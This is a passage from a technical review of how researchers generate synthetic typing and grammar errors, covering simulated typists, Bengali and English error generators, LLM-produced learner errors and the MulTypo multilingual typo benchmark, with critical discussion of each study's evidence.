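where x is the time the finger takes to reach the key and y is the spread (standard deviation) of the points where it lands. Neither can fall below its minimum, x₀ or y₀. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, and F is larger for a less accurate finger. If a were 0.5, halving the time above x₀ would double the spread above y₀. A tap that lands on a neighbouring key causes a substitution, and one that misses every key causes an omission.

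The finger may also tap the same key twice, or carry out two movements in the wrong order. The probability of either depends on the speed of the finger, v:

P(v) = 1 − e^(−kv).

The constant k sets how prone the typist is to these slips. While the probability is low, doubling the speed nearly doubles it.

Lapses follow the same kind of curve, but with time in place of speed. The chance of forgetting to type the next letter is

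P(t) = 1 − e^(−kt),

where t is the time since the typist last read the text, and k is now a measure of forgetfulness. If k were 0.01 per second, the typist would skip about 2% of letters two seconds after a check and 9.5% after ten seconds.

In this model, a "mistake" is a failure to notice an error already in the text. A typist who reads the text for a time T misses a typo with probability p₀·e^(−T), so longer reading catches more typos. A separate, constant probability covers slips that go unnoticed while the typist is watching the finger, which hides part of the keyboard. The simulated typist always has the correct phrase to copy, so it never misspells a word because it doesn't know the spelling.

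### The controller and its reward

A touchscreen has no raised keys to feel for, so typists need their eyes to guide the finger as well as to check the text. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *How We Type* (2020), found that people's movement strategies arise from sharing their attention between these two tasks. Shi and colleagues cite figures from that work showing that people typing with one finger look at the keys about 70% of the time and glance at the text about four times per sentence.

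Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues (2021) modelled this as a control problem in *Touchscreen Typing As Optimal Supervisory Control*, but their program needed a handwritten description of each new keyboard. Its successor, *CRTypist* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), works from screenshots. Typoist keeps CRTypist's design and adds most of the error mechanisms.

In this design, a controller called the supervisor has no direct access to the screen. It relies on a working memory that holds the text typed so far, an estimate of how correct that text is, and a degree of certainty. The certainty decays as e^(−λτ), where τ is the time since the last look at the text and λ is larger for a weaker memory. Every 50 milliseconds, the supervisor can set new goals, sending the eyes to a key or to the text, and the finger to a letter or the backspace key. The eyes see sharply only within a square covering about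 3.5% of the screen image.

In one run, CRTypist was typing "hello world" when the finger hit E instead of R. The eyes were on neither the finger nor the text, so the working memory still recorded the phrase as entirely correct. Its certainty dropped to 67% as time passed without a check. The supervisor then sent the eyes to the text, found the error and pressed backspace several times. It checked again and deleted one more letter.

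Nobody programmed this routine of typing, checking and deleting. The supervisor learned it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The reward for each phrase is

R = (1 − Err^α) − w·t,

where Err is the share of wrong characters in the submitted text, t is the time taken and w is the price of time. The exponent α controls how much small error rates matter. With α = 0.5, leaving 1% of the characters wrong would cost 0.1 of the reward, while with α = 2 it would cost only 0.0001.

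Typoist's supervisor trained for 5 million time steps with proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the supervisor's behaviour. The supervisor also receives the current error probabilities as input, so it can learn to behave differently with a clumsy finger than with a precise one.

In CRTypist, the error rate depends on what the simulated typist is rewarded for, whereas most error generators take it as a setting. When Shi and colleagues changed the reward weights to favour speed and retrained the model, typing speed rose from 28.9 to 30.6 words per minute, and the errors left in the text rose from 0.1% to 1.4%.

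### Fitting the typist to a group of people

Human data come in when the researchers adjust the parameters to match a particular group. They compare the distribution of a measure such as typing speed in people, P, with its distribution in the simulation, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), with M = ½(P + Q).

The distance between the two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. An inner loop searches for the user parameters that minimize this distance, and an outer loop does the same for the training algorithm's settings. For typists who could correct their errors, the measures were typing speed, error rates and use of the backspace key.

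Shi and colleagues then compared the fitted model with the same groups they had fitted it to, so close agreement shows that the model is flexible enough to imitate a group, but not that it could have predicted the group's errors. The mismatches are more informative because they remained after the fitting.

The cleanest comparison comes from three groups who typed without correcting their mistakes. The table gives error rates in per cent, with the human figure first.

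| Group | Substitutions | Omissions | Insertions | Transpositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 3.47 / 2.50 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| People with Parkinson's disease | 12.38 / 12.9 | 1.13 / 2.24 | 6.63 / 2.75 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Elderly people | 5.80 / 4.82 | 10.80 / 10.12 | 4.60 / 0.48 | 0.00 / 0.22 |

Typoist ranks the four kinds of error correctly in every group, including the elderly typists, who most often made omissions. Shi and colleagues attribute these omissions to forgetfulness. CRTypist could not imitate people with Parkinson's disease at all, partly because it had no mechanism for insertions and partly because its reward did not allow for so many errors. The groups were small, however, with eight people in each of the first two and fifteen in the third.

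Typoist is weakest at simulating insertions. It makes fewer than half as many as people with Parkinson's disease and about a tenth as many as elderly people. This may be because its formula for double taps ties them to finger speed. The young adults typed 29.4 words per minute and inserted few letters, while the elderly group typed 4.7 and inserted many. If finger speed falls in proportion to typing speed, k would have to be more than a hundred times as large for the elderly group. Their extra letters probably have some other cause, such as an unsteady hand brushing the screen.

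### Errors that survive correction

Finished text contains only the errors that the typist missed or chose to leave. The 30 Finnish typists in *How We Type* were told to submit sentences without errors. They corrected 9.38% of their keystrokes and left 0.56% wrong, so about one error in 18 remained.

The other large group used Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, with its automatic features off. Their data came from *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), for which 37,370 volunteers copied sentences online. In the 5,140 recordings that Shi and colleagues selected, typists corrected 4.95% of keystrokes and left 3.44% wrong. Their total error rate of 8.4% was slightly below the Finnish group's 9.9%, but they left six times as many errors in the text.

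Correction can also change the mix of errors. If typists make one type of error at a rate m and correct a share c of those errors, the rate in the finished text is m(1 − c). Suppose someone makes eight substitutions and two omissions per thousand letters, and corrects 95% of the substitutions but only half the omissions. The finished text then has 0.4 substitutions and one omission per thousand letters, so omissions are now more common than substitutions. A generator that models only finger movements, however accurately, would therefore give the wrong distribution for a program that reads finished text, and one fitted to finished text would be wrong for a keyboard that has to interpret raw taps.

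Typoist is unusual in simulating both stages, and it matches the Finnish typists' totals well. It corrected 11.05% of keystrokes and left 0.5% wrong, compared with 15.40% and 1.00% for CRTypist. Shi and colleagues tested statistically whether the simulated and human typing differed. The results favoured "no difference" on five measures, but only by factors of 1.7 to 3.3, which is weak support. The model also made 1.47 immediate corrections per sentence, while people made 0.40.

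The mix of surviving errors is much less realistic. When fitted to the Gboard typists, Typoist produced text with a substitution rate of 6.38%, compared with 1.78% for people. Its insertion rate was 0.02% instead of 0.97%, and its omission rate was 0.06% instead of 0.94%. Substitutions made up 99% of the simulated errors and 47% of the human ones. Shi and colleagues count the insertion and omission rates as matches because they fall within one standard deviation of the human average. People vary so much on these measures that a model with no insertions or omissions would also count as a match.

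For the Finnish typists the imbalance was reversed, and every error left uncorrected in the model's 30 runs was an insertion. The proofreading formula may be part of the cause, since it gives every typo the same chance of going unnoticed, whatever its type.

Typoist also simulates autocorrection. When the simulated typist presses the space bar, any word within two edits of the intended word is replaced with it. Because the simulation has access to the intended word, it can't turn a correct word into a wrong one. Real software can, and *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) warns that these new errors are very hard to detect. Turning on autocorrection cut the model's remaining errors from 5.56% to 2.32%. People who used autocorrection left 3.39% wrong, compared with 3.44% for people who didn't. These were different people, and only 148 recordings came from autocorrection users, so the human figures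 don't measure the effect of autocorrection, but they make the model's large improvement look optimistic.

### A cheaper simulation of Bengali typing

A program can simulate how people make typing errors without modelling their eyes or memory. Many people type Bengali with Avro, which turns Latin letters typed on an English keyboard into Bengali script. *Synthetic Error Dataset Generation Mimicking Bengali Writing Pattern* (Sifat, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reduces Avro users' errors to lookup tables, 17 rules for consonant clusters and four probabilities.

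| Change | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter with one that sounds similar | 0.25 | সহজ ("easy") becomes শহজ |
| Replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key | 0.20 | ক (typed with K) becomes জ (J) or ল (L) |
| Alter a consonant cluster | 0.30 | চেষ্টা ("attempt") becomes চেস্তা |
| Insert a letter from a neighbouring key | 0.20 | আমজনতা ("ordinary people") becomes আমজকনতা |

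The tables are based on keystrokes as well as sounds. Avro users type খ as "kh", for example, so forgetting the H produces ক. Unlike Typoist, this generator also simulates writers who don't know how a word is spelled. The letters স and শ sound the same in a word like সহজ, so a writer who is unsure which to use may choose the wrong one without mistyping.

Sifat and colleagues set the four probabilities by surveying 60 Avro users, who were satisfied with the errors the generator made in their sentences. A survey is an easy way to calibrate the generator, but people can report only the errors they remember, which are likely to be ones they noticed and corrected. The survey may therefore reflect the mistakes typists make better than the ones that remain in their finished text.

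In a harder test of the generator, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *BSpell*, used it to add errors to a million newspaper sentences and trained a Bengali spelling checker on them. To make a test set, they had ten people type 6,300 correct sentences at normal speed over 40 days. The generator put errors in 52% of the words in its sentences, while the typists got 36% wrong.

The 52% is about what the probabilities imply. If each applies once per word, a word without a consonant cluster has a 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance of staying unchanged, and so a 0.52 chance of being changed. The exact match is partly luck, since many words contain clusters and the generator rarely adds keyboard slips to short words.

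Rahman and colleagues report that their checker, BSpell, outperformed other BERT-based designs on both the synthetic errors and the real typing, even before it had trained on any real typing. All the designs trained on errors from the same generator, so the comparison supports BSpell's architecture but doesn't show whether errors modelled on Bengali typing are better training material than random edits.

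### AI systems trained on simulated typing

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains or tests an AI system on text typed by Typoist. Shi and colleagues built it to evaluate keyboard designs before trying them on people, and they mention training data only as a possible use. In the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's article *AI that mirrors how humans behave can drive better designs*, Shi again speaks of producing data to guide the development of better text entry systems. The code is public, so anyone could run the experiment.

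The closest example is the training data for a Gboard feature that corrects a whole message with one tap, described in *Proofread* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They ran sentences from the web through a grammar corrector, then inserted errors typical of phone typing, such as missing letters, double taps and taps scattered around the intended key. They passed the damaged sentences through a Gboard simulator, which corrected whatever the keyboard would normally have corrected. Finally, a language model removed unsuitable examples. One result was "Good Moning! hey si, how. a u dou?", which had two accepted corrections because "si" could be "sir" or "sister".

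The Gboard simulator models the keyboard software's corrections, whereas Typoist models a person's proofreading. The simulator removes errors that the keyboard would have fixed before the message was finished, but can leave in whatever the keyboard gets wrong. It doesn't model the typist's own corrections, and that omission suits a feature meant for people who type fast without looking at the text.

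Training on these examples raised the share of good answers from PaLM2-XS, a small language model, from 65.48% to 83.80%. An answer counted as good if another language model judged that it had no grammatical errors and the same meaning as the intended text. The test examples apparently came from the same synthetic data, with labels from human raters, so the gain doesn't show how well the feature handles natural errors. Liu and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without the Gboard simulator, so the value of that step is unknown.

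*KeySense* (2026) is a system for typing with all ten fingers resting on a touchscreen, where a language model has to work out the intended word. The main errors are taps that land beside the right key and accidental touches by resting fingers. The researchers built a physical model of raw taps by measuring where people's fingertips landed for each letter and fitting a distribution to these points. They sampled from it to generate 146,331 faulty versions of 7,700 words. The interface shows grey dots instead of letters, so users have little reason to correct errors mid-word, and the errors reach the language model uncorrected.

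The landing points come from people, but the number of errors per word is deliberately unrealistic. The simulation would otherwise have produced mostly words with very few errors, so the researchers spread the examples roughly evenly from slightly to badly damaged words, based on what they decided the language model needed to be trained on.

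## Learning to make English mistakes from samples of real ones

A designer with a collection of real mistakes can count what people got wrong, instead of modelling fingers, eyes and memory as Typoist does. In *NeuSpell*, a toolkit of English spelling correctors, Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020) measured how much this helps. They took 1.6 million clean sentences and misspelt about 20% of the words in three ways.

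### Misspellings from search logs and tweets

The first generator makes random edits to the inner letters of words longer than three letters. The second looks words up in a table of 109,000 known misspellings of 17,000 common words. When it finds a word, it has a 0.3 probability of replacing it with one of the listed misspellings.

The third works letter by letter, using 20 million pairs of misspelt and correct words from the logs of a search engine. For each intended letter c with neighbouring letters h, Jayanthi and colleagues counted what people had typed:

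P(r | c, h) = count(c typed as r in context h) / count(c in context h).

Suppose the letter A occurs 1,000 times in the context "par", and people typed E in 80 of those cases and A in 900. The generator will then turn "separate" into "seperate" with probability 0.08 and leave that A alone with probability 0.9. If the logs have no example of a three-character context like this one, the generator falls back on two characters, then one, then none.

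The counts include letters that people typed correctly, so the same table determines how many errors to make, where they fall and what form they take. The number of errors is the least reliable of the three, because every pair in the logs contains a misspelling, whereas most words in ordinary writing are spelled correctly.

Jayanthi and colleagues trained five correctors on each kind of error and tested them on real misspellings by learners of English. The larger test set has nearly 70,000 misspellings in 63,044 sentences, and the smaller one, JFLEG, has about 2,000 in 1,601 sentences. The table gives the percentage of misspelt words that the correctors corrected.

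| Training errors | Larger set, mean of five | JFLEG, mean of five | Larger set, BERT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 66.7 | 70.7 | 66.3 |
| Table of misspellings | 68.0 | 73.8 | 61.1 |
| Letters weighted by context | 73.5 | 78.6 | 73.8 |
| Half table, half letters | 76.8 | 81.1 | 77.1 |

The mixture contains half of each of the other two sets, so its lead doesn't come from having more data. The table of misspellings helped less than one might expect from a list of real mistakes, and BERT did worse with it than with random edits. This is probably because the table covers only 17,000 words and adds no new misspellings of them.

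BERT restored 10.8 percentage points more of the misspellings after training on the mixture than after training on random edits, but the share of all words that were right at the end fell from 96.9% to 96.1%. Given that 6.8% of the words were misspelt, BERT must have spoilt about 0.9% of the correct words after training on random edits and about 2.5% after training on the mixture. All the training sets had far more errors than the essays did, which makes a corrector more likely to change words, but this effect was evidently weaker with random edits.

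Tests on synthetic errors alone would have overstated how well BERT corrects natural misspellings. After training on the full mixture, BERT restored 95.3% of new misspellings from the table, 91.5% of those from the letter generator and 79.1% of the natural ones.

In *Correcting the Autocorrect*, Shah and de Melo took their counts from 39,171 typos on Twitter. They treated substitutions, insertions, doubled letters, omissions and transpositions separately. For substitutions they estimated two quantities, the chance that a letter goes wrong and the chance of each replacement once it has:

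P(substitution | c) = f(c replaced) / f(c),

P(c' | c, substitution) = f(c replaced by c') / f(c replaced),

where f is a count. Dividing by f(c) matters because people drop or replace E often simply because they type it often. Unlike the letter generator in NeuSpell, this one ignores the surrounding letters when it chooses a substitution. It has a separate weight for each type of error, however, so its user can turn the overall rate up or down.

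The second stage imitates a phone's autocorrect. The generator passes each misspelled word to a spelling checker, Enchant, and takes the highest-ranked wrong suggestion. For example, "I bought this" became "i booqhtt htis" after the first stage and "i booth hits" after the second. Most of the results are real words. The generator accepts the right word only when Enchant suggests nothing else, so the data represent autocorrect when it fails.

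At the lowest setting, with errors in 3.75% of characters and about 16% of words, a detector reached an F1 of 0.91 on food reviews and 0.84 on film reviews. With errors in 15% of characters, the scores rose to 0.94 and 0.91, partly because there were more errors to find. All the test errors came from the same generator, and NeuSpell dropped 12 to 16 points on natural errors, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the detector would work on real phones.

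### A spelling checker in reverse

Grammatical mistakes are harder to count than misspellings because they depend on the whole sentence. One of the most successful generators for grammar correction makes little attempt to count them. Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Heafield (2019), who describe it in *Neural Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Unsupervised Pre-training on Synthetic Data*, built its confusion sets by running correctly spelled words through the spelling checker Aspell. Aspell ranks its suggestions by similarity of spelling and sound, and the top 20 became the word's confusion set. The suggestions for "walking" included "talking" and "whaling", and those for "has" included "hats", "gas" and "had".

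The generator draws an error rate for each sentence from a normal distribution with mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.2, then picks that share of the words at random. The mean matches the error rate in a sample of learners' writing, and it is the only thing the generator takes from real writers. About 23% of the draws fall below zero, which presumably leaves those sentences without word errors. The generator replaces each chosen word with one from its confusion set with probability 0.7, and deletes it, inserts a random word after it or swaps it with its neighbour with probability 0.1 each. It then makes random letter edits in 10% of words.

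The error generator turned part of a news sentence about students joining a protest by monks into "joining lands with the public band to fight", but learners don't confuse "hands" with "lands". The original sentence, which was supposed to be correct, also contains "come out the streets to joining hands", so the corrector was trained to reproduce a grammatical mistake.

The method still worked. Grundkiewicz and colleagues trained a corrector on 100 million sentences with synthetic errors, then on real learner errors. They tested it on the development set of a 2019 competition, which had 4,384 sentences from essays by learners at three levels and by native English students. Training on synthetic errors first raised the F0.5 score from 42.4% with real errors alone to 48.9%. On a separate set of exam scripts, the score rose from 47.5% to 52.7%. Training on synthetic errors alone gave only 26.8%,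 because the corrector found about one mistake in ten. A larger system built on the same data won the competition's main track with 69.5% on the final test set, half a point ahead of the next team.

### Reversed correctors and error tags

Kasewa and colleagues trained their generator like an error corrector in reverse, to turn correct sentences into faulty ones. But a correct sentence has many possible faulty versions, and a generator that always outputs the most probable one tends to make the same few simple errors.

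In *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2021) specified which type of error the generator should make. They used ERRANT, a program that compares a faulty sentence with its correction and labels each change with one of 25 types. Given the tag for noun inflection, the generator changed "There were a lot of sheep" to "There were a lot of sheeps". The tag for subject-verb agreement produced "There was a lot of sheep", and the tag for determiners produced "There were lot of sheep".

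Some outputs contained no mistake. For example, with the catch-all tag "other", the generator wrote "There were many sheep". Hu and colleagues used their perplexity filter to remove such cases from the Chinese data.

In the notation for error generators, the tag t splits the distribution into two parts:

Q(x' | x) = Σ P(t | x) · Q(x' | x, t).

The sum runs over all the types. The designer can set the first factor, but the second comes from training on real errors. In the following example, which uses invented probabilities, two groups of writers, learners and native speakers, make only three types of error.

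| Error type | Share among learners | Share among native speakers | One possible output | Its probability, given the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 0.6 | 0.1 | "There were lot of sheep" | 0.7 |
| Noun inflection | 0.3 | 0.1 | "There were a lot of sheeps" | 0.8 |
| Spelling | 0.1 | 0.8 | "There were a lot of sheeps" | 0.3 |

The generator drops the article with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 when it imitates learners and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 when it imitates native speakers, which is the adjustment the designer wanted. "Sheeps" can come from either of two error types, so its probability is the sum 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.27 for learners and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.32 for native speakers.

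Setting P(t | x) changes how often each type of error occurs, but not what errors of that type look like. Spelling mistakes make up a larger share of native speakers' errors than of learners' errors, but the generator learned to make them from learners' writing. The imitation native speaker therefore writes "sheeps" more often than the imitation learner does. The real system also produced "sheeps" for the spelling tag.

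Stahlberg and Kumar mostly assigned error types by drawing one at random for each sentence, according to the target frequencies. They also tried generating every type for every sentence and choosing the assignment with the highest total probability. The second method takes 25 times as much work and gave lower scores with all five versions of the generator they compared. They suspect it favours dull, predictable errors.

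Their main experiment used about 60,000 corrected sentences from learners' essays and exams. They replaced what the learners had originally written with new faulty versions from each generator, then trained the same starting corrector on each set, so only the errors differed. On the 2019 development set, the starting corrector had an F0.5 of 33.7%. Training raised this to 50.4% with the learners' own mistakes, 48.0% with errors from the best tagged generator, and 42.4% with errors from an untagged reversed corrector. The tagged errors gave 86% of the improvement that real ones did, and the untagged errors gave 52%.

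Tags helped only one of the two kinds of generator, though. That was a model that predicts individual edits together with their types, and it gave the best results. Tags hurt the other kind, an ordinary model that rewrites the whole sentence, which scored 39.4% or less with them. Stahlberg and Kumar also took the generator's type frequencies from the same development set they used to measure the scores. This is less worrying because the frequencies made little difference in their larger experiment.

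In that experiment they generated errors in 200 million web sentences for the first stage of training. The final score on the development set was 54.7% when error types were as frequent as in that set, 54.5% when all 25 types were equally common, and 51.4% without tags. Training on many types of error evidently helps at this stage, in almost any proportion. A combination of five correctors trained this way scored 74.9% on the competition's test set, compared with 73.7% for the best earlier system.

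For the final stage of training, Stahlberg and Kumar tested whether frequencies from one group of writers help with that group's writing. They grouped the development set by the writers' level of English, measured the frequencies on half of each group, and tested on the other half, about 500 sentences per group. These are the F0.5 scores in per cent.

| Errors in the training data | Beginners | Intermediate | Advanced | Native |
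|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real learner errors | 50.3 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 42.1 |
| Synthetic, beginners' frequencies | 47.4 | 46.2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Synthetic, intermediate frequencies | 47.1 | 46.0 | 40.9 | 38.0 |
| Synthetic, advanced frequencies | 47.1 | 46.2 | 37.1 | 39.1 |
| Synthetic, native frequencies | 47.8 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 42.9 |

Stahlberg and Kumar emphasize the bottom right-hand corner, where synthetic errors with native frequencies beat learners' real errors. The margin is 0.8 points on about 500 sentences, so I would not put much weight on this result.

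Training data with native writers' error frequencies beat the other synthetic mixtures in every column, including the one for beginners. If matching the group mattered most, beginners' frequencies should have worked best on beginners. The native mixture, which has more punctuation and spelling errors and fewer determiner errors, may be better training material for every group.

### Errors written by large language models

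The training text of a large language model already contains much faulty writing, so the model needs few or no examples of errors. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (trained further) versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on 9,000 to 31,000 examples of human errors per language. Each model then put errors into a million clean sentences. The table shows F0.5 scores for correctors trained first on these errors and then on the human ones.

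| Training data | Estonian | Ukrainian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human errors only | 67.5 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| Spelling-checker method, then human errors | 68.1 | 72.9 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2, then human errors | 70.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |

The learned errors added 2.0 to 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 to 1.5 for the method of Grundkiewicz and colleagues. Much of that advantage doesn't require a large model. Errors from a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters led to scores of 69.7% in Estonian and 76.3% in German, though in Ukrainian they did worse than errors from the spelling checker.

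Luhtaru and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5, a commercial model, with four examples and a list of error types to include. On 100,000 sentences per language, prompting and fine-tuning led to final scores within 0.7 points of each other. GPT-4-Turbo cost several times as much and did no better in a smaller comparison.

The generated errors were less convincing than these scores. Annotators reviewed 100 Estonian sentences from each generator and found problems with 25% to 45% of the edits. Many of these edits replaced a word with a synonym, which isn't an error, or changed the meaning of the sentence. The GPT models made fewer such edits, but the fine-tuned Llama's mix of error types was closer to the human mix. All the generators produced too few word order and missing punctuation errors, and the correctors trained on their output were poor at fixing those types.

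More recent work suggests that prompted models have the same weakness. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data* describes a prompt that has a model identify mistakes students are likely to make, apply them to a sentence and then correct the result.

In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025), 52% of the errors generated this way concerned verbs. The share is about 18% in the two collections of learner English that White and Rozovskaya tabulated in *A Comparative Study of Synthetic Data Generation Methods for Grammatical Error Correction* (2020). The two counts use different categories, but that can hardly explain a threefold difference. More than 80% of the generated examples also had two or three grammatical errors, a regularity that real writing lacks. The 2025 paper used rules to add the typing errors.

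A model's errors can look natural one at a time and still be too uniform. The same happens in program code. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that annotators took 83.7% of the model's faulty programs for human work and found them more plausible than real students' programs, which were messier.

Some researchers steer the model towards the mistakes of a particular group. *RILEC* (2026), a study of the mistakes that Russian speakers carry over into English, included ten real examples in each prompt. Of 800 sentences that Claude 2 generated, the researchers dropped only six for closely resembling others. The remaining 794 aren't near-copies of each other, but they could still repeat the same few mistakes.

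A model that imitates mistakes without real examples can produce a caricature. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), a model imitating a Polish beginner who spells English by ear wrote "Translejt de following lajn from English tu Chinese". Half of the eight words are misspelt, more than twice the error rate of the most error-prone collection that Náplava and colleagues used.

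Fine-tuning on annotated learner texts seems safer. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) describes a model that writes whole essays containing errors instead of adding errors to correct ones. With enough data, automatic essay scorers trained on these essays generally did better than scorers trained on ordinary synthetic essays. On one collection of exam scripts, they matched or slightly beat scorers trained on real essays. The synthetic essays had broadly the right types of error for each level of ability, but they were repetitive and had the wrong density of errors. Training a scorer requires only essays that are typical of each grade, so these results may not carry over to training a corrector, which has to find individual mistakes.

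Other projects use a language model for only part of the work. *RoLegalGEC* (2026), a collection of faulty Romanian legal sentences, uses random noise, confusion lists or prompted models, depending on the type of error. For Arabic, *Towards the Development of Balanced Synthetic Data for Correcting Grammatical Errors* (2025) pairs a generator with a model that labels error types so that the types can be balanced. Balanced data are unrealistic by design, but Stahlberg and Kumar's result of 54.5% with equal frequencies suggests that this does little harm early in training.

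*BLiSS 1.0* (2025) can be used to check whether a model has picked up learners' habits. It compares real learner errors with artificial ones placed elsewhere in the text to test whether a language model is sensitive to where learners make mistakes. Most checks on generated errors cover the type of error but not its position.

### Transfer to other groups of writers

The main objection to learned generators is that they reproduce the kinds of mistakes made by the writers in their training data. A corrector trained on their output may then work well for those writers but badly for others.

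White and Rozovskaya's experiment seems at first to confirm this. They compared the spelling-checker method with a generator that collects corrections from 2,000 sentences of the competition essays and applies them in reverse. Where it has no correction to reverse, it changes the number of a noun, the form of a verb or the choice of preposition. Both methods added errors to the same news text, and the correctors trained on the results had the same design. On the competition essays, which had supplied the corrections, the corrector trained with the second generator scored higher, with an F0.5 of 25.1% against 22.3%. On exam scripts by other learners, it scored lower, with 22.4% against 28.8%.

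Most of the reversal comes from spelling mistakes, which make up 9.6% of the errors in the exam collection and about 5% in the competition's development set. The learned generator makes few of them. White and Rozovskaya repeated the comparison with ten times as much text, and the learned generator again scored lower on the exam scripts, 26.0% to 30.0%. When they first ran an ordinary spelling checker over the scripts, it scored higher, 34.2% to 30.4%. Its grammatical errors transferred well enough to the other learners, and a standard tool can handle the spelling mistakes it rarely makes.

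NeuSpell's letter probabilities also transferred successfully. They came from people typing into a search engine, but produced better training data for learners' essays than random edits did.

The gap between learners and native speakers is wider. Grundkiewicz and colleagues entered a second system in the competition, for a track that allowed almost no learner data. It used the same synthetic errors but was then trained on Wikipedia edits instead of about a million sentences by learners. On the development set, a system of the same size and design that had trained on the learner data scored 8.7 points higher on beginners' essays, 9.3 higher on intermediate ones and 6.1 higher on advanced ones. The learner data brought no visible benefit on essays by native speakers, where the two systems scored 50.1% and 50.0%.

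The most direct test of the objection would be to train a generator on the errors of people with one first language and test the corrector on the errors of people with another, but none of these experiments does this. A Russian speaker who leaves out articles and a German speaker who misplaces verbs need different corrections, and a generator trained on one speaker's errors is unlikely to produce the other's.

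For some purposes, researchers still prefer to write the rules themselves. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) examines whether mistakes in a prompt change how biased a language model's answers are. Its generator inserts determiner, preposition, verb and spelling errors at rates from 5% to 30%, and takes details such as the proportions of verb errors from learner collections. The experiment has to vary the type, place and number of errors one at a time, which is difficult with a generator that has learned all three together from real writers.

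## Testing language models with keyboard typos in twelve languages

Few languages have large collections of corrected mistakes, so a generator that learns from real errors is hard to build for Armenian or Tamil. Keyboard layouts are much easier to find. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, used the layouts of twelve languages to build a generator called MulTypo, and tested 18 language models with it. MulTypo is a simple form of process simulation. It accounts for where the keys are and which hand presses them, but unlike Typoist, it does not simulate the typist's eyes, memory or proofreading.

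### The algorithm on one sentence

The user sets a typo rate, the number of typos per word. At a rate of 10%, the nine-word sentence "They walked past the quiet lake in the morning" would get 0.9 typos, which MulTypo rounds to one.

1. Draw a word w with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, P(w) = √|w| / Σ√|w|. The square roots in this sentence add up to 18.2, so "morning" has a probability of 0.145, "lake" 0.110 and "in" 0.078. Suppose the draw gives "lake".
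2. Draw a letter. The first letter has weight 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with even steps between them. In "lake", the A has a 22% chance, the K 33% and the E 44%. Suppose the draw gives the A.
3. Draw one of the four operations in the table below.
4. Check that the result is allowed and differs from the original. If not, draw another operation.

| Operation | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
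| Replace the letter with its neighbour on the same row | 28.25% | lske |
| Insert a neighbouring letter after it | 15.25% | laske |
| Delete it | 28.25% | lke |
| Swap it with the next letter | 28.25% | lkae |

MulTypo can swap A and K because the left hand types A and the right hand types K. It would not turn "morning" into "morinng", since the right hand types both N and I. It can also swap the last letter of a word with the space after it, as when "der Teile" becomes "de rTeile" in a German example.

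Multiplying the probabilities of the three draws gives about 0.7% for "lske". The random generator described at the start gave it 1/950 (about 0.1%), the same as "lpke", which MulTypo can never produce.

At higher rates, the generator repeats the procedure and halves a word's weight each time it adds a typo to that word. A typo rate of 70% would put seven typos in a ten-word sentence. Some words may get two, so the share of faulty words is usually a little below the typo rate.

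Liu and colleagues based these settings on earlier research, which found that long words have more typos, that people seldom get the first letter wrong and that insertions are the rarest of the four types. They use the same weights for all twelve languages and change only the keyboard.

MulTypo also leaves digits and number words alone, because a typo in a number could change the correct answer to a question. The rule covers any word that contains a listed digit or number word, so taken literally it also protects "phone" and "money", which contain "one", and "often", which contains "ten".

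The public Python package, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, differs slightly from the method in the paper. It also uses keys above and below the intended one, and its insertions are double presses of the same key, so tests that use the package will have a different mix of errors.

### How natural the typos look

Liu and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences with typos as natural or unnatural. MulTypo generated the typos in half of the sentences, and a generator that applied the same four operations but ignored the keyboard layout produced those in the other half. In English, people judged an average of 10.00 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.79 of the other generator's. In Arabic, the averages were 6.00 for MulTypo and 6.60 for the other generator, but the difference was not statistically significant.

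The paper is inconsistent about how many languages this test covered. The text describes seven, with MulTypo significantly ahead in six. But the results table in the conference version (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has twelve rows, one per language, and another table lists at least 15 participants for each of the twelve. The preprint's results table has only the original seven, with identical figures. The team most likely added the other five languages to the results without updating the text. MulTypo is significantly ahead in all five, and so in eleven of the twelve. Averaged over the twelve, people judged 8.8 of its sentences natural, compared with 6.2 of the layout-blind ones.

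Some of the added rows are weaker evidence, because nine of the 15 judges for Georgian and eight each for Armenian and Bengali were not fluent speakers. The instructions are a more serious problem. Participants read that natural typos resemble those people make on a physical keyboard, with adjacent-key errors as an example. MulTypo is designed to use adjacent keys, so participants were partly checking whether it did so. The test also had no genuine typos as a control, so nobody can tell whether 10 out of 15 is a good score.

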